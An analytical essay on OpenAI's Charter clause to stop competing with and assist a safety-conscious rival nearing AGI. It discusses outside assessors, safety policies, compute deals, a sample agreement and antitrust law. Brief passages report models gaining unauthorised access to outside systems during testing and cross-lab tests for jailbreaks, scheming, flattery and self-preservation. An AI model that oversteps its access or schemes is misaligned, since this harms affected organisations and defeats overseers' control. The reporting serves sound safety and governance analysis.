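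An outside body could see much more of a rival's models than OpenAI's directors are likely to. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR can report what it finds, but it has no authority to make OpenAI act on it.

Assessors also work on terms the labs set. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Two months later OpenAI announced its first four resident assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*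 (2026), AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx found that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for this work and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Apollo's terms show what restrictions such a judge might face in writing a verdict. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise. A rival would have more reason to be guarded than OpenAI, which invited its assessors in, because the assessors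 would be deciding whether OpenAI owed the rival help.

Outside assessors also have conflicts of interest. They need the labs' goodwill to get access, and some do business with them. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which looks to Mowshowitz like contract work. OpenAI seems aware of the problem, because the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues (2026) recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns. If every leading lab had arrangements like these, an outside body could supply the facts about a rival and leave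 the decision to the Foundation's board.

### Is it a "safety and security" decision?

Whether OpenAI classifies the decision as a safety and security issue may matter more than who makes it. The PBC's directors normally weigh shareholders' interests against the mission. On safety and security issues, under the restructuring agreements, they must consider only the mission and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

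Suppose the directors believe that standing aside would raise the chance of AGI benefiting humanity from 60 to 65 per cent but wipe out most of the shareholders' investment. If this is a safety and security decision, they have to ignore the investment, so the five-point gain means they should stand aside. If the same choice about the same rival is an ordinary business decision, they could decide that a large, certain loss to investors outweighs a modest, uncertain gain for the mission.

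A good textual argument supports treating the decision to honour the clause as a safety decision. OpenAI put the clause under "Long-term safety" and presented it as a safety measure. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists a commitment by the PBC to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. It would be odd to keep a safety promise in the Charter and then treat the decision to honour it as purely commercial.

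The agreements' narrower language supports the other side. Delaware's version covers safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise and its technology", and the rival's technology is not OpenAI's. The SSC's remit is how OpenAI develops and deploys models. An agreement to leave a market and hand over valuable research also closely resembles a merger or an asset sale, which the agreements cover separately.

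Kolter reads his committee's remit broadly. He told the Associated Press, in an interview that Fortune (2025) published, that its concerns ran from AI that could help make weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. But these are harms OpenAI's products might cause, and his comments don't settle whether the question of who should build AGI is also a safety issue.

The Safety and Security Committee might be able to settle which standard applies by taking the matter up. In a November 2025 update, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the attorneys general had defined safety and security issues to include all actions and decisions of the committee's members. This applies only when members act in their committee role, so they could not bring in any subject they liked. They could, however, ask whether OpenAI should keep training its next model while a careful rival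 was about to reach AGI, which is plainly a question about model development. That would cover the promise to stop competing, but the promise to assist would be harder to fit in. OpenAI might then have to consider only the mission when deciding whether to stop, but also shareholders' interests when deciding what to give the rival.

OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the contract that sets out the SSC's approval right. It has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security". Until it does, the PBC's board would probably be the first to decide whether the matter falls under that term, and deciding that it does would reduce the board's own discretion.

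Labeling the decision a safety issue would not guarantee that OpenAI stood aside, either. The directors would have to consider only the mission, not money, but they would still have to decide whom they trusted with AGI. They could sincerely believe that humanity is better off with OpenAI in front, and the mission leaves room for that view. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, although Delaware's summary still describes the mission as including safe development.

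### The judge OpenAI once agreed to

OpenAI has agreed at least once, in its contracts with Microsoft, to let outsiders decide whether it has achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the provision from July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration. The Charter's definition of AGI was too vague to settle such a dispute.

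In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI signed an undisclosed agreement that set a financial threshold for AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold is easier to check than the Charter's definition, but it measures something different. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular product that fell well short of AGI, and a lab that had built AGI might earn less because it chose to give much of it away.

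In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. On 27 February 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later they announced new terms. Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI provision was no longer in effect. His history includes no declaration that went to the panel in the six months it was part of the deal.

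Two rich companies with good lawyers and opposing interests therefore found it easier to drop the question than to keep a judge for it. They could use fixed dates instead, which served their purpose well enough. A date would not work for the clause, because the danger it addresses depends on how close the laboratories are to AGI.

The Microsoft panel also had an easier job than a judge of the clause would have. It would have examined an existing system at the request of a company eager to prove its case, while a judge of the clause would have to forecast what another company was about to build and then assess that company's values. Microsoft could insist on outside verification because it had a contract to bargain over, but no rival is a party to the Charter, so none is in a position to demand a panel from OpenAI.

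The panel is still a useful precedent on timing. The companies agreed on it before anyone had declared AGI, when neither could be sure whom a ruling would favour. OpenAI could likewise name a standing panel for the clause now. If it waits until a particular rival is close to AGI, every nominee will seem to have been chosen to help or hurt that rival.

### Giving the two terms some content

Even a well-chosen panel would need to know what "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" mean. The terms overlap, but a laboratory could fit one and not the other. It might be careful but plan to hand AGI to a dictator, or mean well but lose control of its models.

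"Value-aligned" presumably covers both the Charter's mission and its promise to avoid undue concentrations of power. Mission statements are weak evidence of a lab's values because any lab can easily write one. Better evidence would be who controls the lab, whether anyone can overrule its executives for the public's sake, and what it has refused to do when refusing hurt its business.

Anthropic faced a test of this kind in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, even though the government threatened to cut it off. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems. Altman said that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic but still hoped to reach a deal with the Pentagon, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. After that,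 OpenAI could hardly cite Anthropic's refusal as evidence that their values conflict. A judge who thought that elected governments should set such limits might still count the refusal against Anthropic, so even good evidence about a rival's values would need interpretation.

"Safety-conscious" is easier to break down. A judge could look at four things:

- whether the lab has published a safety policy that would actually constrain it, and has kept to it;
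- whether outsiders have assessed the lab and could publish what they found;
- how often its models have caused serious incidents, and how it responded;
- whether someone without a financial stake can stop a release.

#### Safety policies

Anthropic weakened its safety commitments in February 2026, when it rewrote its responsible scaling policy, which sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. It no longer promises to pause development if it thinks its models are unsafe. Jared Kaplan told Transformer that the company had hoped its one-sided commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but they had not. He said that if Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, it would have no real credibility to talk about risks. Holden Karnofsky, one of the policy's originators, added that the old commitments had created pressure to underplay models' capabilities in internal risk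 assessments. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer accepted that the reasoning was coherent but found the change disquieting because it abandoned the principle of not building what you can't confidently make safe.

A judge at OpenAI could cite this change as proof that Anthropic is no longer safety-conscious enough. But Anthropic still promises to follow its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. If OpenAI stopped competing and helped, Anthropic would be more likely to have that lead and be bound by the stricter policy, though Google or another developer might still be too close behind. Even so, a judge who considered only how Anthropic behaves in a race would be penalizing it for conditions the clause is meant to end.

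OpenAI's policy has also proved flexible. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, calls for the company to stop developing a model further once it reaches a "critical" level of capability in certain fields, but leaves the safeguards for such models to a later update. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra as the company's first model at that level, in cybersecurity, and said it required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training and testing as the model approached the threshold. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI reached the threshold before updating the framework, and so had to improvise the safeguards. It also criticises a second, narrower framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with state and European law. Neither company now has a written policy that would reliably stop it in a close race.

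#### Assessments and incidents

METR's exercise in early 2026 applied a common procedure to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it flagged. Taking part counts modestly in a lab's favour, and staying out at least leaves a judge with less evidence. A safety index that graded all the labs would save a judge some work, but its compilers would already have made the hard choices, such as how to weigh a frank incident report against a missing policy.

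Incident records do not clearly distinguish the leading labs. During 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing. Not For Private Gain thinks OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that xAI's Grok tended to post racist messages and to create sexual images of adults without their consent and of children. Those failures have little to do with losing control of a powerful system, but they suggest that xAI releases products without much care. They would also count as safety failures under Kolter's broad reading of safety.

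Counting incidents also makes a lab that investigates itself and publishes the results look worse than one that does neither, because a judge can only count the incidents that come to light. How fast a lab noticed a problem, whom it told and what it changed are probably better evidence than the number of incidents.

#### Whether the bar is fixed or relative

This evidence suggests that Anthropic would pass a test that held it to OpenAI's own standard, despite its weaker pause commitment. xAI would probably fail. Google and Meta are harder to place because both gave METR access, but both are run as part of large public companies with no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation above them. OpenAI can claim an advantage over them because its Safety and Security Committee answers to the Foundation, a charity, and has delayed releases, though most of the Foundation's directors also govern the business.

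OpenAI never said whether the standard a rival must meet is fixed or relative to OpenAI's own conduct. If it is fixed and high, perhaps no lab meets it, including OpenAI, and the clause will never apply. A relative standard fits the clause's purpose better, because if a rival is about as careful as OpenAI and more likely to reach AGI first, OpenAI makes nobody safer by racing it, whatever faults they share. A judge who fails a rival could check for bias by asking whether OpenAI would pass the same test.

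### Foreign and state-backed projects

The Charter does not restrict the clause to American projects. In 2018 OpenAI wrote of creating "a global community" to work on AGI's challenges. Its language had changed by August 2025, when it said in a letter about California's AI regulation that it was "critical that US-led democratic AI prevails" and described democratic values as foundational to its mission (OpenAI, 2025). A company that believes this would probably interpret "value-aligned" to exclude any project under the Chinese government's control, even one with careful engineers.

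That reading has reasonable grounds. An authoritarian government with sole control of AGI would clearly be an undue concentration of power, which the Charter warns against. Trust between American and Chinese developers is also low. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of creating more than 24,000 fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities, as Transformer reported. But copying a competitor's model is evidence about a lab's commercial honesty more than its safety, and a judge should not treat every company in a country as one project. A private Chinese lab that opened itself to outside assessors would at least deserve to be judged on the evidence.

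A project run by the US government, or by several democracies together, would fit OpenAI's recent language much better, but the judge would still have to ask who could use the system and for what. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that an elected government may want uses that the labs have ruled out. State projects also tend to be secret, so the judge would have less evidence than with a private rival. An alliance that admitted inspectors from several countries would be easier to assess and would concentrate power less, so it is probably the strongest state-backed candidate under the Charter's principles.

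## What stopping and assisting would involve

If a judge found that a rival qualified, OpenAI would have to stop competing with it and start assisting it. Stopping could mean anything from cancelling a training run to closing the company, and assisting could mean anything from sharing some research to merging with the rival. The promise is meant to make the rival less hurried, so a step that left it in just as much of a hurry wouldn't serve that purpose, however much OpenAI gave up.

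### Ways to stop competing

The most natural way for OpenAI to stop racing towards AGI is to end frontier training, the very large runs that produce its most capable models. Engineers could halt a run within hours, save its state and resume it later. But if researchers kept finding better training methods through small experiments, OpenAI could restart from a stronger position. It would have to stop that research too, including the part its AI agents now do.

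Withholding new models would be easier than stopping training, as OpenAI showed with GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI could reverse the decision in a day. But continuing to train in private could make the race worse, because the rival would still have to worry that OpenAI would reach AGI first and would know less about how close OpenAI was.

OpenAI could also leave particular markets, such as coding tools. This would relieve some of the commercial pressure on the rival, because a lab that is losing customers has a reason to rush its next release. But OpenAI's customers might go to a third developer, which would then have more money to race with. Business customers also need time to switch. In May 2026 xAI gave about two weeks' notice before shutting down several Grok models, and Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes an angry developer who had just paid to switch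 to one of them. OpenAI would also have contracts to honour, so an orderly exit would probably take months, and customers who had left might not come back.

Closing the whole business would be the most complete way for OpenAI to stop competing, but probably the worst. OpenAI could not reverse the closure, it would lose the revenue that could have funded its assistance to the rival, and its researchers could join whichever lab paid most, even a careless one.

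Hua and Belfield (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust*, list several more steps that OpenAI could take alone: slowing its research, moving researchers to safety or applied work, or putting them on leave. For legal reasons, they prefer a move into safety work to a shutdown. Such a move also suits the purpose of the clause, since researchers who keep their jobs are less likely to take what they know to a third lab. The rival would still need a way to check that OpenAI had changed direction, which an outsider couldn't easily do because safety and capabilities research often use the same models and computers.

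### Ways to assist

The table compares six forms of help. The times are rough estimates that assume both companies have already agreed.

| Form of help | What the rival receives | Time to start | Can OpenAI take it back? | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Results, tests, code and advice | Days | No | Safety findings can reveal trade secrets |
| Staff | Researchers' time and know-how | Weeks | They can return, but what they taught stays | Employees can refuse or resign |
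| Computing capacity | Use of chips and data centres | Weeks | Yes, after a notice period | Contracts with suppliers; export controls |
| Code and model weights | Software and the numbers that make up a trained model | Days | No | Theft, existing licences, export controls |
| Money | A grant, a loan or payment of bills | Days | Only a loan, or money not yet spent | Investors' consent |
| Merger | The whole company | A year or more | Hardly | Regulators and investors |

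Sharing safety research would require the least sacrifice, but OpenAI already owes much of it to everyone because it committed in the Charter to "driving the broad adoption of such research across the AI community", whether or not anyone is close to AGI. To count as assistance under the clause, the help should include something OpenAI doesn't give to everybody, such as unpublished results, detailed records of its models' failures, or tests that it keeps secret so that developers can't train models to pass them.

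Computing capacity may be the most useful thing OpenAI could lend. If it stopped frontier training, it would have a lot to spare and would still have to pay for much of it. Its suppliers might have to agree before another company could use their machines. The rival's software would also have to run on them, which would be easier for a lab like Anthropic, which already runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

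Giving the rival OpenAI's model weights looks less sensible. A rival close to AGI presumably has a comparable model, and every extra copy is another target for thieves. OpenAI's training methods would be more valuable to the rival, but they could also bring AGI sooner. OpenAI never said whether it meant to help the rival build AGI faster or more safely. Helping it move faster might make sense if a careless third lab were close behind. Otherwise, OpenAI's staff would be more useful working on safety.

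The rival can refuse any of this help, except what OpenAI publishes. It might fear that borrowed staff would leak information, or that it would come to depend on OpenAI's computers. Anthropic turned down a merger approach from OpenAI's board in 2023.

### Computing deals between rivals in 2026

AI developers already supply each other with computing capacity on a large scale. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's xAI. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts this at more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips, available within the month. Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom is for much more, 5 gigawatts, but that capacity only starts to arrive in 2027. The SpaceX deal is therefore better evidence that one developer can provide another with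 computing capacity within weeks.

Both sides had commercial reasons for the deal. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, compared with the tenfold it had planned for, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). xAI was using only 11 per cent of its chips' capacity, according to an internal memo reported in the Miami Herald (2026). Analysts told Fortune (2026) that the deal's real purpose was to give SpaceX a famous customer to show investors before its share offering. Anthropic said the capacity would serve its paying subscribers, and it raised their usage limits the same day.

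Anthropic is to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, and either company can leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX kept competing, and was training its next model, Grok 5, at its larger data centre, Colossus 2, according to share-offering documents quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic later booked capacity there too, and Google also became a customer. Complying with the clause would be much harder for OpenAI, because it would have to stop competing and help the rival even if helping were unprofitable.

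Musk did set conditions for Anthropic somewhat like those the Charter sets for a rival. Three months after calling the company "evil", he said he had spent a lot of time with its senior staff to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and was impressed. He also reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. This is a crude version of what OpenAI promised. There is no published standard, and as Willison points out, Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

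The lease might not last, either. Soon after SpaceX disclosed the three-year terms, Musk said the company had committed to only six months, a limit its filing didn't mention, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. Gizmodo reported that he promised a "reasonable off-ramp" but said SpaceX might need the computers back if supply got "super tight". A lender can easily take back computing capacity, which protects it, but a rival can't plan two years of careful work around machines it might lose in three months.

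### Cooperation on safety

OpenAI and Anthropic worked together on safety testing in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the interface that paying developers use, after Anthropic relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered.

The Claude models did well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were less resistant than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. On questions meant to expose made-up answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of scheming in tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI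 Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic checked OpenAI's models for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse.

OpenAI warned against drawing broad conclusions from these comparisons. In one test, its staff replayed conversations that people had devised to trick particular OpenAI models. Claude did well on that test but might still have weaknesses that nobody had looked for. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 before the results came out, so the results were less useful for checking its newest work.

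The exercise gave each company an outside check on its models, and OpenAI credited Anthropic's tests with covering some unfamiliar situations. It is a weak precedent for the clause because neither company slowed down or handed over an unreleased model. That same month, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The companies could evidently cooperate on safety during a commercial dispute, but full assistance would require Anthropic to give OpenAI's staff much more access.

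#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has a more permanent arrangement. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and "capabilities of concern", according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. By February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used the agreement to write guidance on questions that could help with cyber or biological attacks, according to the forum's *Progress Update*.

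This helps because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. The Forum also protects each member's intellectual property, which suits companies that plan to keep competing. A lab carrying out the clause would have to share some of the secrets that this arrangement protects.

In April 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began using the Forum to share information about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* described this as protecting their commercial edge against Chinese rivals. The three companies were defending their joint lead without any of them giving up its place to another. Even so, they were unsure how much the law let them share, according to a report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics.

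#### A planned standards body

In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to open a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027. They modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order lacked support inside the administration.

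The authority would set rules for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. It would also work out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of the reporting. The stop-and-assist clause is one such commitment, so the authority could in principle add the detail it lacks, but nothing in the reported plans suggests that it will. Its enforcement powers were still unclear in September, and all three companies could follow common standards while continuing to compete.

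### A sample agreement

A "case-by-case agreement" under the clause could borrow from these arrangements. The following sketch uses invented numbers.

1. OpenAI, the rival and an outside assessor that both accept sign the agreement. The OpenAI Foundation approves it.
2. The agreement runs for two years, to match the Charter's example trigger, and the parties review it every six months.
3. OpenAI ends frontier training and research into more capable models. It goes on selling its existing models but releases no stronger ones.
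4. OpenAI lends the rival one gigawatt of computing capacity, shares its unpublished safety research and sends safety researchers who volunteer to go. It keeps its model weights.
5. The rival limits the computing power it spends on making models more capable. It passes agreed safety tests before each larger training run and before each release.
6. The assessor inspects both companies' computing records and talks to their staff. OpenAI learns whether the rival is keeping its promises but does not see its trade secrets.
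7. If the assessor finds that the rival no longer qualifies, the rival has 30 days to put things right. After that, OpenAI recalls its staff at once and its computers over 90 days. It can resume training after six months.

OpenAI and the rival would probably argue first over the third term, since a company that still sells ChatGPT is still competing in the ordinary sense. Read strictly, the term would require OpenAI to leave the market. Letting it keep selling its existing models seems a reasonable compromise, as long as it doesn't spend the proceeds on preparing to rejoin the race to build AGI. The revenue would pay for its help to the rival, and the models would do little to speed up that race.

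The limit in the fifth term matters because a loan partly reserved for safety can free the rival's own capacity for capabilities work. Suppose the rival has two gigawatts and uses 0.2 for safety and 1.8 for making models more capable. OpenAI lends it one more and requires that half of the loan go to safety. The rival could comply and still move its own 0.2 to capabilities, leaving 0.5 gigawatts for safety and 2.5 for capabilities, an increase of 39 per cent in capabilities. If the agreement instead held capabilities at 1.8 gigawatts, the remaining 1.2 would be free for safety, six times as much as before.

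The seventh term is the hardest to get right. The longer OpenAI stays out, the further it falls behind and the less the rival has to fear from its return. Lending the rival computers gives OpenAI more lasting leverage, provided the rival has come to depend on them. But a rival that expects OpenAI to return at short notice has a reason to hurry, which would defeat the purpose of stopping. Six months' notice is an attempt to balance OpenAI's leverage against the rival's incentive to rush, and nobody has tested whether it would work.

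The parties would need to settle most of this before the clause is triggered, because a year of negotiation would use up half of the two years in the Charter's example. A merger would probably take even longer, so it would be a poor first step even if both companies eventually wanted one.

### The danger of concentrating power

If one leading lab used its computers and staff to help another, customers and governments would have fewer labs to choose from, and nobody else might be strong enough to check the leader's claims. The Charter only partly answers this concern. In it, OpenAI promised to avoid "enabling uses" of AGI that unduly concentrate power, which is narrower than promising never to help a leader. OpenAI could argue that lending computers isn't such a use and that "unduly" allows some concentration for the sake of safety. But if the rival later used AGI to dominate everyone else,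 OpenAI would plainly have enabled it.

OpenAI's more recent statements make the objection harder to answer. In April 2026 Altman promised to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few" and wrote that AI labs alone should not make the key decisions about AI. He expressed a similar view in his "ring of power" post, which Euronews quoted.

The best reply is that OpenAI could make its help conditional. Before providing any computers, it could require the rival to give outsiders a veto over the most dangerous uses of AGI and to commit to offering access on published terms. OpenAI has no such influence over a rival that wins without its help. If one lab was going to pull far ahead anyway, such an agreement could leave power less concentrated than an open race would. But if several labs were going to reach AGI within months of each other, they might keep one another in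 check, and OpenAI's withdrawal would remove one of them.

OpenAI's conditions for helping would also lose their force once the rival had AGI, when they would matter most. The rival might need OpenAI's computers badly enough to keep its word before then, but afterwards it might not need OpenAI at all. Any limit on how the rival uses AGI would therefore have to be in its governing documents before the help began, and a court or government would have to be able to enforce it. A private contract that only OpenAI could enforce would be too weak.

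A third lab such as Google could restrain the leader, but it would also keep pressure on the leader to move quickly. Hua and Belfield find the same trade-off in competition law, where an agreement that preserves more competition is more likely to be lawful but does less to end the race. They suggest making the race less intense while leaving some viable competitors. A temporary loan comes closer to that than a merger, because OpenAI would remain a separate company that could compete again if the rival abused its position. A merger, which OpenAI said in 2019 it was willing to consider, would concentrate the most power and be the hardest to undo.

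## How antitrust law treats an agreement to stop competing

American antitrust law allows OpenAI to decide on its own to stop competing to build AGI. It can cancel its training runs, withdraw its products and move its researchers to safety work without giving a reason. Agreeing with a competitor to do these things could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute since 1890, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, all of which require at least two parties.

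OpenAI made the Charter's promise alone and no rival has signed anything in return, so the promise by itself is probably not an agreement under section 1. But OpenAI also said it would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements" with the rival. Each of those would be an agreement between two competitors that one of them should stop competing, which is close to what the statute most clearly forbids.

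The agreement can be unwritten. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court looked for a conscious commitment to a common scheme, which companies can make in a phone call. Suppose OpenAI's executives told a rival when they planned to halt training, and the rival replied that it would then spend an extra six months on testing. A court could infer an agreement from that conversation even if each company announced its decision separately.

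The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, can also bring a case over an offer to stop competing that nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to set out terms for ending a price war with its only competitor. The comparison is distant because OpenAI's clause requires nothing of rivals, but making an offer in public evidently does not protect a company from an FTC case.

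OpenAI could avoid most of the antitrust risk by stopping work without talking to the rival and publishing its safety research for everyone. That would keep its promise to stop competing and a little of its promise to assist. But this legally safest way to honour the clause would also give OpenAI the least say in how the rival uses the extra time, because OpenAI would have nothing to bargain over. In the sample agreement, the rival limits the computing power it uses for capabilities, and OpenAI couldn't obtain that limit by acting alone.

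### How a court would judge the deal

Under the per se rule, courts condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up markets, regardless of their effect. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges for such agreements, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years.

The closest precedent for the clause may be *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), a case about courses for the bar exam. HBJ, a national company, and BRG, a local one, had competed for law graduates in Georgia. HBJ agreed to stop and gave BRG an exclusive licence to its course materials and trade name in return for a share of the revenue. BRG agreed to stay out of the rest of the country. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. The Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful on its face. HBJ had stopped competing with BRG and started assisting it, which is what OpenAI says it would do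 for a qualifying rival.

BRG paid HBJ, whereas under the clause the company that leaves would also give its rival valuable help, so it would be hard to accuse of greed. Customers would lose a supplier either way, and section 1 mainly protects customers. Still, judges reserve the per se rule for practices they know well. As far as is known, no court has dealt with a company that left a market and helped its competitor because it feared what both were building. OpenAI's lawyers would have a decent argument that a court should examine the agreement more closely before condemning it.

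The closer look is called the rule of reason, and it usually has three steps. First, the plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The defendant then offers a justification related to competition, such as a better product. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same thing.

A plaintiff could probably show harm to competition, the first step, if OpenAI were one of only a few leading labs. The harm need not be a higher price. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, an arrangement they had presented as joint research and patent sharing. They settled, so no court ruled on the merits, but the government argued that customers and the public lose when competitors agree to hold a technology back.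 An agreement to halt frontier training fits that argument fairly well.

#### Restraints that serve a larger project

A promise not to compete can be lawful when it supports a legitimate deal. For example, someone who buys a bakery will want the seller to promise not to open another one next door, because a competing shop would make the purchase worth much less. Lawyers call such a promise an ancillary restraint. The doctrine goes back to *Addyston Pipe* (1898) and requires the restraint to be subordinate to a genuine collaboration and reasonably necessary to it.

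Antitrust law would allow some of what OpenAI might promise. For example, OpenAI researchers who spent a year at the rival would learn its secrets, so the rival might refuse to take them unless they agreed not to work on OpenAI's frontier models for a while afterwards. A promise that the whole company will end frontier training is much harder to defend as necessary to the assistance, because the rival could use borrowed staff and computers just as well if OpenAI went on training.

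The Charter's wording makes OpenAI's legal position worse. OpenAI adopted the clause to end a race, and the clause puts assistance second, so a plaintiff could quote it to show that ending competition was the main purpose.

The loan of computing capacity seems the least risky part of the sample agreement, since labs already lease capacity to each other while competing. The rival's limit on capabilities spending seems at least as risky as OpenAI's halt. Under the two terms together, two of the leading labs would be agreeing to restrain their own research, and customers of each could claim they were getting slower progress.

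### Why safety is a weak defence

OpenAI would answer that the agreement exists to prevent a catastrophe. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners to win work, leaving the public with dangerous buildings and bridges.

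The clause reflects almost exactly the same worry as the engineers' argument. The Court rejected the argument without deciding whether the engineers were right about the danger. It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good policy, so a defendant could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful in its industry. The Court added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

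The Court accepted that ethical rules can regulate competition and even promote it, so the society might have defended a narrower rule, such as one against deceptively low bids. For AI labs, the law seems to allow agreements on how to make a product safe, but not agreements not to make it. Under that distinction, labs may agree on a common test for dangerous capabilities that each can pass in its own way and at its own speed. A lab's pledge to stop so that a rival needn't hurry is probably unlawful.

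The Court's reasoning did not depend on how big the danger was. The facts of the engineers' case do differ, since the engineers were protecting their fees and nobody at the time was talking about the end of the world. A judge who believed AGI might kill millions of people would surely look for a way to let the labs cooperate, but would have to explain any departure from the Court's reasoning. OpenAI would have to sign the agreement before it knew whether any judge would depart from it.

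A better defence is that the collaboration creates something new. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), thousands of composers had pooled their songs and sold them under one licence at one price. This was literally price fixing, but the Court refused to apply the per se rule because the blanket licence was a different product that no composer could have offered alone. OpenAI and a rival could make the same argument for a joint safety project that needed both companies' data and staff.

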